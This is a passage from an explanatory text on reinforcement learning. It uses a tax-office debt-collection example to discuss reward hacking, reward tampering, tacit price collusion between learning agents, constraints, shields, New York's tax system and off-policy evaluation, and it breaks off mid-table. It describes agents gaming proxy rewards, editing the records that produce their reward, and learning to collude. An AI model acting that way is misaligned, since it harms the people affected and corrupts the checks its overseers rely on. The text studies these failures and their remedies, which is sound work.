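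But if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour. An office could therefore approve a handful of collection schemes and let the agent pick one. The proxy may still fail to distinguish a better scheme from a worse one. Closures without a write-off were unhackable among the three schemes in the table, yet they gave the agent no reason to choose the scheme worth 69 over the one worth 60.

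### From hackable to hacked

An agent trained on a hackable reward may never hack it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that an agent is very unlikely to find. An agent rewarded for washing dishes might in theory have a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. The two rewards would then conflict, but the agent is too unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes for this to be a practical concern.

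In experiments by Pan and colleagues, training on a deliberately imperfect reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some such experiments, the true return first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An office that ran a short trial might see only the rise. A better algorithm or a longer training run could then make the results worse, even though nobody had changed the reward.

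A less strict definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, compares the agent with a *reference policy*, such as what the collectors do now. In the version given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. At the tax office, closures and money collected correlate from month to month because a payment brings in money and closes the account.

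Whether an agent has hacked its reward then depends on how good the collectors are. An agent that levies everybody at once has a policy worth 60. If the collectors already remind first and levy late accounts, their policy is worth 67, and the agent has hacked its reward. If they remind first but write off half the late accounts at random, their policy is worth 58, and the agent counts as an improvement, although levies have risen from 25 to 100 for every 100 debtors. The definition is only as good as the "true" reward that somebody has written down, and here that reward counts only money.

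### What the theory of incentives adds

Economists studied this problem in human workers long before anyone trained a tax agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. Critics of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores expect teachers to concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces but let quality fall or wear out the machines.

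In their model, the worker divides effort t among the duties. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the work and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each measure. The best contract maximises the combined surplus of employer and worker:

> B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

B is the benefit to the employer and C the cost of the effort to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay uncertain, which grows with the worker's aversion to risk, r, and with the errors in the measures, whose variances and covariances make up Σ. The worker chooses t in response to the pay, so a higher rate for one duty draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure one duty, the less an employer should pay for results in another that competes for the same attention. A fixed wage is sometimes the best contract, even when a good measure of output exists and workers respond strongly to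 pay based on it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a poorly measured benefit can cause trouble even without risk aversion, so the problem can also arise for an agent that maximises expected reward. An employer who cannot measure what matters can weaken a person's incentives, or pay a fixed wage, and rely on other motives. A debt collector on a salary, for example, may still open the post and telephone debtors. This remedy is harder to apply to a reinforcement learner, which has no other motives unless its designers supply them in some form. The equivalent of a fixed wage is a constant reward, which is unhackable only because all policies score the same, so the agent learns nothing from it.

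Two of their other recommendations do apply to agents. Where performance is hard to measure, employers can restrict what workers may do instead of paying for results. They can also give the duties that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. For example, the tax office could let the agent choose when to send reminders and leave hardship cases to collectors.

The work needs to be divided carefully, because the agent's decisions affect which accounts reach the collectors. Suppose the agent handles all early accounts, collectors handle the late ones, and the agent's reward stops when an account changes hands. A reminder is then worth 49 to the agent and a levy 60, so the agent levies everybody and no late accounts reach the collectors. The office avoids this by not letting the agent issue levies.

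### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Some gaps in a reward are careless mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, think that most are unavoidable. They compare a reward to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. The two kinds of document have gaps for similar reasons:

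| Why the document has gaps | In a contract | In a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Nobody thought of the situation | The agent causes a side effect that nobody considered |
| Cost | Drafting another clause takes too long | Engineering another term takes too long |
| Feasibility | A court could not verify the facts | No known method can learn the task from such a reward |
| Waiting for information | The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the reward |

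Contracts work anyway because people do not read them in isolation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but law and custom supply terms for both. Similarly, a debt collector told by her manager to close more files will probably not seize a man's wages on the day of his wife's funeral. No clause forbids it, but she knows what people would think of her and what the manager would have said if asked.

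The agent in the tax example has no such knowledge. Its state contains only "early" or "late", and its reward counts only closures. Common decency would stop a collector from exploiting what the reward leaves out, but the agent will exploit it if doing so raises the return. Adding the funeral to the records would not be enough, because the reward would still give the agent no reason to wait.

This contrast between people and agents has limits, because norms restrain employees unevenly and strong incentives can overcome them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. But a teacher who cheats does so only with her own pupils, whereas an agent's policy repeats the same exploit on every account where doing so increases its reward.

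An employee has interests of her own, while the designer chooses the agent's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this also makes the agent easier to manage, but only while the written reward matches what people value. Once the two differ, the agent may do well by its reward at people's expense, even if it doesn't resent its employer or conceal a plan.

Language models complicate the comparison because they have learned from human writing, including writing about funerals, debts and decency. A language-model agent at the tax office could probably explain why the levy should wait, and that knowledge might help it fill gaps in its instructions. But if the office trained the model further with closures as the reward, the model would become more likely to levy promptly, whether or not it could explain the objections. The office would therefore have to check what the trained agent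 does as well as what it can explain.

### Sellers that learn high prices

A proxy can serve the organisation that wrote it while harming others. Suppose a shop's directors want to maximise profit through lawful competition. Whether the profit comes from lawful competition is hard to measure, so they reward their pricing agent for profit alone. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when two such agents set prices in the same market.

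The simulated market had two sellers, each run by a Q-learning agent. In every period, each agent chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. The competitive level is the price at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. An agent's state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Each agent's reward was its own profit. The agents first chose prices at random, then explored less over time. They could not communicate and had no information about demand.

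Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session ended when neither agent's preferred action in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. The economists then measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

> profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and 85 per cent in the combination studied most closely.

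Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high because the agents had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut each other. They forced one agent to cut its price for one period and then let both follow their learned policies. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. In about half the sessions, each agent's policy was an exact best response to the other's, and in the rest the losses from not responding perfectly were small.

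Collusion also depends on the discount factor. The threat of a price war does little to deter an agent that gives little weight to later profits, and at a discount factor of 0.35 the gain fell to 16 per cent. Most of that 16 per cent may be a rounding effect, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price. An engineer who raises the discount factor so that a pricing agent plans further ahead may therefore also make collusion easier.

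Other changes reduced the gain without eliminating it:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, moderate random swings in demand | 80% |
| Two sellers, larger random swings in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

Such agents may learn too slowly for a shop to train them from scratch on live sales, but training them in advance greatly shortens the wait for collusion. With middling settings, a session took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Profits began to rise well before then, and a firm could train its agent in a simulator, where a whole session takes seconds. An agent trained against one opponent may not cooperate with another at first. When the economists paired agents from different sessions, the profit gain dropped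 from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

The harder objection is that the experiments were unrealistic. The simulated market was simple, and the economists mostly tested complications one at a time. They did not test lasting changes in one seller's costs, which a rival could mistake for an attempt to undercut it. In their main experiments, competing agents also used the same algorithm. Real sellers may use different ones, which might make coordination harder. The results show that ordinary Q-learners can learn to collude without instructions, but not how often shops' software does so.

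Calvano and colleagues explain that competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and these agents make none. In 2018, the US Federal Trade Commission discussed the problem at a hearing, and the Canadian and British competition authorities published papers on it. In a policy article, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still difficult to assess.

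One proposal is for authorities or courts to demand a suspect pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. A regulator cannot rerun a meeting between two sales directors, but it can make one program cut its price and see how the other responds. A firm's compliance department could run the same test. It might find that the agents punish price cuts even when there are no incriminating emails and nobody ordered a price agreement.

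A tax office shares its debtors with banks and landlords. If they also use agents that learn, then when one agent levies quickly, the others may learn to act sooner. The success rate that the office measured before deployment may not hold afterwards, and a reward that seemed harmless for one agent could contribute to a race among several to collect first.

### Repairing the reward

The natural response to an agent that levies everybody is to penalise levies. Suppose the programmer keeps the reward of 1 for every closed account and subtracts c for each levy.

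- If c is below 0.05, levying at once still scores highest.
- If c is above 0.05, the agent sends reminders first. It then writes off every late account, because a write-off earns the full 1 and avoids the charge.

The second policy is worth 49 in money, less than the 60 the office had before the repair. No value of c makes the agent remind first and then levy. The programmer has to notice that the agent gets credit for write-offs and remove that credit. After that, any c between about 0.1 and 1 produces the right policy.

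Even the repaired reward is hackable in the formal sense. At c = 0.6, it gives 0.5 to reminding and then writing off, and only 0.4 to levying at once, although levying at once is better in money terms. But a fully trained agent chooses neither, because reminding and then levying scores 0.68. Designers can therefore get the right behaviour from a reward that misranks inferior policies. They could confirm that the behaviour was right here only because somebody had already solved the example by hand.

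Sutton and Barto caution against adding rewards for intermediate steps. Suppose the office gives the agent a bonus of 5 for each reminder, to encourage gentle treatment, and also lets it extend a deadline for free so that a late account becomes early again. If a debtor has no money and nothing to seize, the office would like the agent to write the debt off, for a reward of 0. But the agent can keep extending the deadline and sending reminders forever, gaining 4 each time after the cost of the reminder. With γ at 0.9 this is worth about 19, so the agent keeps sending letters instead of writing off the debt. Sutton and Barto suggest putting guidance about intermediate steps into the agent's initial value estimates instead. The agent can then correct those estimates through experience, while the reward stays the same.

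The repair may also have to start before training. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, rather than from the model's outputs as in ordinary machine learning. They write that choosing a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy" and recommend documenting the choice so that outsiders can examine it. At the tax office, even a short review might have led someone to ask why a write-off counted as much as a payment.

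### Human judgement as the reward

If nobody can write the reward down, the office can train a reward model on people's judgements. The model can capture things that closures don't measure, such as whether a letter is needlessly threatening. But its prediction is still a proxy for people's judgement, which may itself be a proxy for the result. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly gave it a high reward.

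Timing can mislead human judges as well. Suppose staff at the tax office rate each account after one month, when 80 of 100 levied debtors have paid but only 50 of 100 reminded debtors have. If they rate payment highly, the reward model will score levies higher, for the same reason that an agent with γ at 0 favours them. To avoid this, the staff would need to follow the reminded accounts through to the end, or judge the policy as a whole.

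Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They would train a policy on such a reward in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before anyone deploys it. Feedback can also help correct a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a reward repaired with its method has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. This would keep the tax office from doing worse than its collectors, by the standard the feedback is meant to express. The guarantee is modest if the collectors' present practice is poor.

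Automatic checks can fail too. Suppose the office rewards an agent when the case-management system lists an account as closed. If the agent can edit that system, it can change the entry and leave the debt unpaid. Researchers call this *reward tampering*, because the agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. A simpler precaution is to calculate the reward from bank records that the agent cannot edit.

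### Checking results that the agent does not earn

An auditor can look for damage in figures that are not part of the reward. In the tax example, either the number of levies or the cost of collection would show the problem soon after the agent started work. She should compare these figures with those for similar accounts that collectors still handle, because levies might also rise in a recession.

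This works only for harms that somebody thinks to measure. The office's accounts do not show how many plumbers gave up their trade after losing a van, so the auditor would have to ask debtors, read complaints and examine individual files. It also takes time, because a levy's effects on next year's tax do not appear until next year, and by then the agent may have levied everybody on its list.

Managers will be tempted to add a useful audit figure to the reward. This may improve the agent's behaviour, but it makes the figure less useful as an independent check, because the agent is now rewarded for improving it by any means available. For example, if the office penalises the agent for levies, a fall in levies no longer shows that debtors are better off. The agent may have found a way to collect the same money that the office does not count as a levy. The auditor therefore needs at least one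 measure that has never been part of the agent's reward.

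## Rules the agent must not break

An agent that pays a penalty for each levy will still levy whenever the money is worth more than the penalty. Some rules leave no room for that. A collector may not seize the wages of somebody whose appeal is pending, whatever the size of the debt. Engineers use the word "constraint" for both the penalty and the prohibition, and for two other arrangements that protect debtors in different ways:

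| Constraint | Example at the tax office | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Each levy costs the agent 30 | Any number of levies, if each earns more than 30 |
| Limit on an expected cost | At most 0.3 levies per account on average | More levies than that in a bad month |
| Limit on the probability of a breach | At most a 5 per cent chance of more than 30 levies per 100 accounts | A breach in one batch out of 20 |
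| Ban on an action in a given case | No levy on an account under appeal | A levy where nobody has recorded the appeal |

A penalty needs no new technique, because the designer subtracts it from the reward. But the agent switches from levying every late account to levying none as soon as the penalty passes 40, the value of a late levy. An office that wants to levy some late accounts but not all has to set a limit instead.

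### A limit on the average

Suppose the head of the office allows at most 0.3 levies per account on average. Reminding everybody and then levying every late account gives 0.5, which breaks the limit. Writing off every late account respects it but is worth only 49, compared with 67. If q is the probability that the agent levies a late account, then

> value per account = 49 + 18q
>
> levies per account = 0.5q

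The best permitted policy is therefore to remind first and levy a late account with probability 0.6, which is worth 59.8. Early levies would waste the allowance, because each adds only 11 to the office's return, while a late levy adds 36.

This is a constrained MDP, and a small one can be solved exactly as a linear program. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Both the return and the number of levies are weighted sums of these frequencies, so standard software can find the best combination. For larger problems, designers often use a *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into a price:

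> L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ C(π) − 0.3 ]

J is the expected return of policy π, C is its expected number of levies per account, and λ (lambda) is the price of a levy. The designer sets the limit, and the algorithm searches for the price at which the agent just meets it. Here that price is 36, which makes reminding and then levying worth 67 − 0.5 × 36 = 49. Reminding and then writing off is worth the same, so the agent can mix the two without loss. (The price is 36 rather than 40 because a late levy comes one step after the account opens, and the discount factor is 0.9.) Managers can also use the price to check their limit. If they think a levy does less than 36 worth of harm, the limit is too strict.

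A learning algorithm can find the price λ by raising it when levies exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below the limit. Suppose it changes λ by ten times the difference. A round in which the agent levies every late account then raises λ by 2, and a round without levies lowers it by 3. If the agent always takes whichever action looks best, it eventually levies all late accounts in 60 per cent of rounds and none in the others. The average levy rate meets the limit, but a debtor's treatment depends on the month in which her account turns late. Designers can avoid this by having the agent learn a random policy directly, or by averaging the policies from many rounds. The agent also exceeds the limit while λ is still rising from 0 to 36, so the office would not want it to learn on real debtors.

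The office has to be careful how it counts levies, because the standard discounted model gives later levies less weight, just as it does later rewards. A levy on a late account counts as only 0.9 of a levy, so the agent could levy two-thirds of late accounts and the discounted count would still be 0.3 per account, although a third of all debtors would have faced a levy. Keeping to the limit also depends on debtors' behaviour staying the same. If a recession raises the share of accounts that turn late from 50 to 70 per cent, an agent that still levies 60 per cent of them will impose 0.42 levies per account.

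### Identical files, different treatment

The best permitted policy may treat two debtors with identical late accounts differently, taking one's wages and writing off the other's debt, solely because of a random draw. This is normal for constrained MDPs. A deterministic policy seldom uses up an allowance exactly, so the agent does better by mixing a policy that stays under the allowance with one that exceeds it.

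The agent also needs only a limited amount of randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) considers long-run average rewards with a finite number of states and actions. It proves, under a condition on how the states connect, that an agent with K cost limits never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves a similar result for discounted rewards. An office with three limits and a million states might therefore need random draws in only three of them. Many people could still pass through those three states. The tax example has one limit and one state where the agent randomises, and half of all accounts pass through it.

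Giving every late debtor the same 60 per cent chance of a levy is a weak defence of the draw. Equal chances were the appeal of Diamond's coin, but it allocated a benefit that only one person could have, whereas the tax office does not have to use up its allowance of levies. Nor would it help to replace the draw with a rota that levies three of every five late accounts in the order they fall due, since a place in the queue is no better a reason for treating identical files differently.

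An office that refuses to draw lots has to levy either every late account or none, and the limit rules out levying them all. Treating late accounts equally costs the office 10.8 per account, the difference between 59.8 and 49. More detailed records can reduce that cost. Suppose half of the late debtors have a steady job, and a levy on them succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is worth 60. A levy on the others succeeds 40 per cent of the time and is worth 20. The average value of a levy is still 40.

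| Treatment of late accounts | Value per account | Levies per account | Who faces a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write off all | 49 | 0 | Nobody |
| Levy a random 60% | 59.8 | 0.3 | All late debtors |
| Levy those with a job | 62.5 | 0.25 | Nobody |
| Levy those with a job and a random 20% of the others | 63.4 | 0.3 | Late debtors without a job |

The best policy still uses a draw, but the office would now lose only 0.9 per account by dropping it. Without the draw, the office would still do better than it did with the draw and the poorer records.

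With enough fields, almost every file becomes unique and draws become very rare. The agent then ranks debtors by the estimated value of a levy and stops where the allowance runs out. But a debtor just above the cutoff may differ from one just below it only by an error in the estimate, or by a detail such as the day the account opened. Adding fields helps only as far as the office could defend treating debtors differently because of them. Having a job is a plausible ground for a levy, because it bears on ability to pay. A postcode would be much harder to justify, even if it predicted payment equally well.

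### Limits on the chance of a breach

An agent that averages 0.3 levies per account will impose more than 30 levies in about 45 per cent of batches of 100, if the accounts are independent. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of this. To keep it below 5 per cent, the agent can levy just under 47 per cent of late accounts, and the value per account falls to about 57.4.

The methods for enforcing a limit on an average also work for a chance constraint. The designer defines a variable that is 1 if a batch exceeds 30 levies and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of a breach. The state must then include the number of levies so far, so that the agent can tell how close it is to the limit. With that count, the agent can do better than a fixed percentage by levying freely at first and holding back near 30. But it would then treat debtors whose accounts become late at the end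 of a batch more leniently.

The office can also limit the risk to each person. It might forbid a levy whenever the chance that the account is legally protected exceeds one in 1,000. A penalty in the reward would have to be 40,000 to have the same effect on late accounts, and hardly anybody would recognise the rule from that number. With either the rule or the penalty, the agent needs accurate estimates of a rare event. An auditor would have to check about 3,000 levied accounts and find none protected before she could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

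### Bans and shields

The simplest technique for a rule with no exceptions is *action masking*. Before the agent chooses, a separate program removes the forbidden actions from its list. A policy that works with probabilities gives those actions a probability of 0 and scales up the rest. In Q-learning, the designer also has to apply the mask when the agent calculates its targets. Otherwise the agent will value sending a reminder as though it could levy later, even where the law forbids a levy.

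The agent can obey a ban and still defeat its purpose. Suppose debtors can appeal once their account is late, the law suspends levies on those who appeal, and the office ultimately collects nothing from them. As more debtors appeal, reminders become less valuable to the agent, because fewer late accounts are open to a levy. Once more than 39 per cent of late debtors appeal, an early levy is worth more than a reminder, so the agent levies everybody at first notice, before anyone can appeal. To protect the right of appeal, the office would need a second ban, on levying anyone who has not had a reminder.

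A mask that checks one action at a time can also let the agent reach a state where it cannot avoid a breach. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, deal with this by planning ahead. Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in up to 2 litres a second, so a controller that waited until the tank was nearly full would act too late. Their *shield* therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

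They build the shield in three steps:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step".
2. The designer supplies a rough model of everything the environment might do. It needs no probabilities, but it must not leave out anything that can really happen.
3. An algorithm treats the two as a game against the environment and finds every position from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to such positions.

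The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and replace an unsafe one. Replacement doesn't require redesigning the agent, and it also works on an agent that has finished training. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn when the shield replaces its choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the unsafe choice, but this does not guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe choices. They also consider giving the unsafe choice the reward that its replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop making it. With both methods, the shield has to stay in place after training.

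Suppose every debtor who receives a levy notice from the tax office may demand a hearing within 30 days, and staff can hold 40 hearings in that time. Sending 41 notices might then break the rule, even though no single notice does. A shield would stop the agent at 40 notices, because every debtor might ask for a hearing. If only one debtor in ten usually asks, the office could send about 300 notices and rarely run out of slots, so the shield would block most of the notices it could send. A chance constraint would allow more notices but would sometimes leave a debtor without a hearing in time. The office has to decide whether the law tolerates that. It could also hire more hearing staff.

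A shield's guarantee covers only what its model covers. If staff fall ill and can hold only 20 hearings, the shield will still allow 40 notices. Shields and masks also depend on the records, so neither can protect an appeal that is still unrecorded in the post room.

### New York State's tax collections

New York State's tax department combined several of these techniques in a system that went live in December 2009. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes the earlier process. The department collected about $1 billion a year in overdue taxes from more than a million debtors. Managers used rules of thumb, such as the size of the debt, to decide whether cases went to the call centre or to field staff. The call centre put every debtor, whether a chronic defaulter or someone who had missed a first payment, through the same sequence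 of a telephone call, a *warrant* (a public claim on the debtor's property), and then a levy or a seizure of wages.

The department built the new system with IBM. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) gives the technical details. The state consists of about 200 facts about a taxpayer, including last year's payments and the number of days since the last warrant. The actions include letters, calls, warrants, levies, field visits, moving the case to another unit, and doing nothing. The reward is the money collected. The agent learned offline, from the histories of about 200,000 taxpayers.

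Limits entered the method in three ways.

- *Legal and business rules.* Staff wrote about 300 rules, which worked as bans. One forbids a levy unless the state already has a valid warrant, and another forbids letters to taxpayers who have recently promised to pay. A rules program applied them to each case and marked every action as allowed or not.
- *Staff time.* A levy takes 0.09 hours of work, a telephone call 0.14 and a field visit 0.625. Each unit has a fixed number of hours a day, 225 in the case of the call centre.
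- *Caps on numbers.* In the published example, the department allows at most 5,000 levies and 2,000 calls a day. The cap on calls has no effect, because 225 hours are enough for only about 1,600.

The learning method alternates between estimating and allocating. It first divides the taxpayers into segments and estimates how much each action adds to long-term collections in each segment. A linear program then distributes the actions:

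> maximise Σ R(x, a) · M(x, a), subject to Σ C(x, a) · M(x, a) ≤ B

M(x, a) is the number of taxpayers in segment x who get action a, R is the estimated gain from that action, C is the staff time it takes, and B is the time available. Every taxpayer gets exactly one action, which may be "no action". The method then re-estimates the gains, assuming future actions will follow this allocation. In the two-state example, a late account would be worth 24 instead of 40, because the agent could levy only 60 per cent of late accounts. Ordinary Q-learning would value every late account as though staff always had time for a levy.

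Abe and colleagues compared learning with staff limits against ordinary learning followed by an allocation within those limits. They used records of charity mailings and of a department store's marketing, with limits that they made up. Learning with the limits did better, and on the charity data the advantage was about 4 per cent of the value of the original policy.

New York's method also simplifies the standard constrained MDP. The standard version limits the total cost over the whole course of a case, but New York's applies the limits at each point in time, which suits staff hours better. It assumes that collection does not much change the overall mix of taxpayers.

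The resulting policy was random. In one segment of 1,625 taxpayers, the program moved 201 cases to a district office and took no action on the other 1,424. The formal policy gives each taxpayer in such a segment a 12 per cent chance of being moved. The bans or the workloads of particular offices may have caused some of the difference in treatment, because the program also took those into account. But Abe and colleagues attribute the split to limited resources, so some similar debtors were probably treated differently because there were too few staff.

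The system had considerable autonomy. Each week it triggered more than 30,000 automated actions and assigned more than 8,000 pieces of work to people. A project team of 5 to 15 people checked the rules and the allocations.

Revenue from overdue taxes rose by $83 million, or 8.2 per cent, from 2009 to 2010. The department issued 9 per cent fewer warrants and 3 per cent fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22 per cent and revenue per levy by 11 per cent. IBM's press release *New York State Recovers Millions of Dollars in Tax Debt* gives the overall rise as 7 per cent.

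The people who built the system reported these figures, which compare one year with the next. There was no control group, although the software could run two models against each other. Revenue had normally grown by 2 to 4 per cent a year, and Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million of the first year's increase. But revenue had grown by 6 per cent in 2009, and the same growth the next year would have left only about $22 million to explain. They say 2009 was exceptional because banks had begun to match their customers against the state's list of debtors, which exposed many new accounts to levies. They had expected 2010 to be harder, with fewer staff and a weak economy. The higher yield per action is better evidence that the system chose its cases well, since neither a recovering economy nor extra staff would obviously explain why fewer levies brought in more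 money. The published results do not include complaints, successful appeals or wrongful levies, so they give little evidence of how well the 300 rules protected taxpayers.

### Standards, conflicts and changes in the law

New York's published rules cover things a computer can look up, such as whether an address is valid. Under its broader mission, the department is supposed to take actions "commensurate with each debtor's situation", and no database field records whether a levy is commensurate. Lawyers call words like "commensurate", "reasonable" and "proportionate" *open-textured*. Such words clearly apply in some cases and clearly don't in others, but people have to decide the cases in between as they arise.

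A programmer can replace the standard of proportionality with a number, such as a ban on levies above a quarter of a debtor's wages. The agent can obey that rule perfectly, but a fifth may be too much for a carer who is behind with the rent, while someone with large savings would barely notice losing half. More rules can cover these two cases, but there will be other hard cases that they miss. Proportionality also depends on whether a milder step would have worked, and when a debtor's wages have already been taken, nobody has observed what would have happened under an instalment plan.

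The office could train a model on past rulings to predict whether a court would find a levy proportionate. This might help to sort the files, but it turns a ban into a limit on the probability of a breach, which is hard to estimate. A court can also depart from its past rulings. A more cautious design bans levies in clearly disproportionate cases, allows them in clearly acceptable ones, and sends the rest to a collector. If a fifth of late accounts are doubtful, a collector has to decide 10 cases for every 100 debtors. She needs enough time to decide them well, so the office should count her hours among its limits, as New York did with telephone calls.

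Rules may also contradict each other. For example, one rule may oblige the office to levy before a debt expires, while another suspends levies while a hardship claim is open. If the debt expires in ten days and a claim takes thirty, a mask that enforces both rules leaves the agent with no action. A shield has the advantage of revealing the conflict before the agent starts work, because the algorithm that builds it will find that no safe strategy exists, provided the office's model includes such a case. The office still has to decide which rule gives way. Legal systems have principles for this, such as preferring the more specific rule, but lawyers often disagree about how to apply them.

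Conflicts between limits on averages can be harder to see. With at most 0.3 levies per account, the tax office cannot collect more than 68 per account before costs. If management also requires at least 75, no policy meets both limits. A Lagrangian method might not reveal this. It would keep raising the penalties for breaking the two limits, and the agent would go on breaking at least one of them.

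When the law changes, the office can update a mask overnight, but the agent's estimates take longer to adjust. Suppose a court ruling leads half of all late debtors to appeal. The mask blocks levies on their accounts from the first day, and the agent keeps sending reminders because its estimated value for a reminder is still 67. As the agent learns from the new cases, that estimate falls towards 58. Once it drops below 60, the value of an early levy, the agent begins to levy people at first notice. A check in the week after the ruling would find nothing wrong. If the ruling changes the meaning of a word such as "dependant", the old records use the wrong definition, and somebody has to reclassify them before the agent can learn from them.

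### Limiting the learner's own influence

Some recent work tries to limit how much power an agent gains by learning. *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, considers a program that picks which of several AI agents will handle a task, such as looking for fraud. If the program learns from reward, it may come to pick the same agent nearly every time. The paper treats this concentration as a risk in itself, even when the chosen agent performs well.

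Their remedy is a hard limit on the policy. After each task, the program adjusts its weights much as REINFORCE does. If the new weights fall outside a permitted set, a *projection* moves them back to the nearest point inside it:

> θ ← Π [ θ + α · r · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ) ]

Here Π is the projection and r is 1 for a correct result and −1 for an incorrect one. People outside the learning process define the permitted set, which includes a cap on how often the program may favour one agent and a minimum amount of exploration. Whenever the projection corrects the weights, the system also raises an alarm or blocks the update. Such limits are easy to verify because they concern the program's own probabilities, whereas a limit on levies per account also depends on what debtors do.

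The design was tested in simulation, with seven agents, three financial settings and 250 steps per run. *Concentration* is the average probability of the most favoured agent.

| Setting | Reward, no learning | Reward, fixed ranking rule | Reward, learning without limits | Reward, learning with limits | Final concentration without limits | Final concentration with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
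| Fraud detection | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.358 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Payments monitoring | 0.165 | 0.436 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Financial reporting | 0.239 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The limits barely reduced the reward, but they also changed little. In two settings the program still ended up giving one agent about 95 per cent of the probability, and in the third the limits made no difference. A fixed rule that ranked the agents by score, with no learning, earned the most reward in all three settings. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz object that, judging by its actual selections, the fixed rule also relies too heavily on one agent, although its concentration in their own results was below 0.27.

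The experiments show that a projection can stop a learner from settling completely on one option. However, they relied on a perfect evaluator that marked every result immediately, synthetic rewards, and a fixed mix of tasks, which are the conditions a bank would find hardest to supply. The paper leaves mistaken or hostile feedback to future work and assumes that somebody has chosen a sensible cap.

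The case for a cap on concentration depends on what the agent is choosing between. A bank may have good reason to keep using several fraud detectors, since the preferred one could fail or miss a new kind of fraud. If the tax office's agent would otherwise levy every late account, a 95 per cent cap on any one treatment would make it write off one in twenty at random. The other nineteen debtors could reasonably ask why the office did not write off their debts too.

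## Testing a policy before use and controlling how it changes afterwards

A tax office can check that a program enforces a ban on levies by reading its code. Reading the code won't show whether a new policy will collect debts well, because that depends on how debtors respond. Past case files aren't enough to establish this either, because they record only what happened after the choices collectors actually made.

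*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform, using records of decisions made under a different policy. An office would want this estimate before letting an agent act on a real account.

### Reweighting old records

The best-known method, *importance sampling*, gives extra weight to records in which staff happened to do what the candidate policy would have done. Let π be the candidate and b the *behaviour policy*, the one that staff followed. The weight of a record is

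> w = [π(a₁ | s₁) ÷ b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) ÷ b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

with one factor for each decision. The estimate is the average of w × G over all records, where G is the return.

Suppose the collectors reminded 80 per cent of early accounts and levied the rest, and levied half of the late accounts and wrote off the others. The candidate reminds everybody and then levies every late account. A typical set of 1,000 records would look like this, with γ at 0.9:

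| Record | Number | Weight | Return | Number × weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, debtor pays | 400 | 1.25 | 99 | 49,500 |
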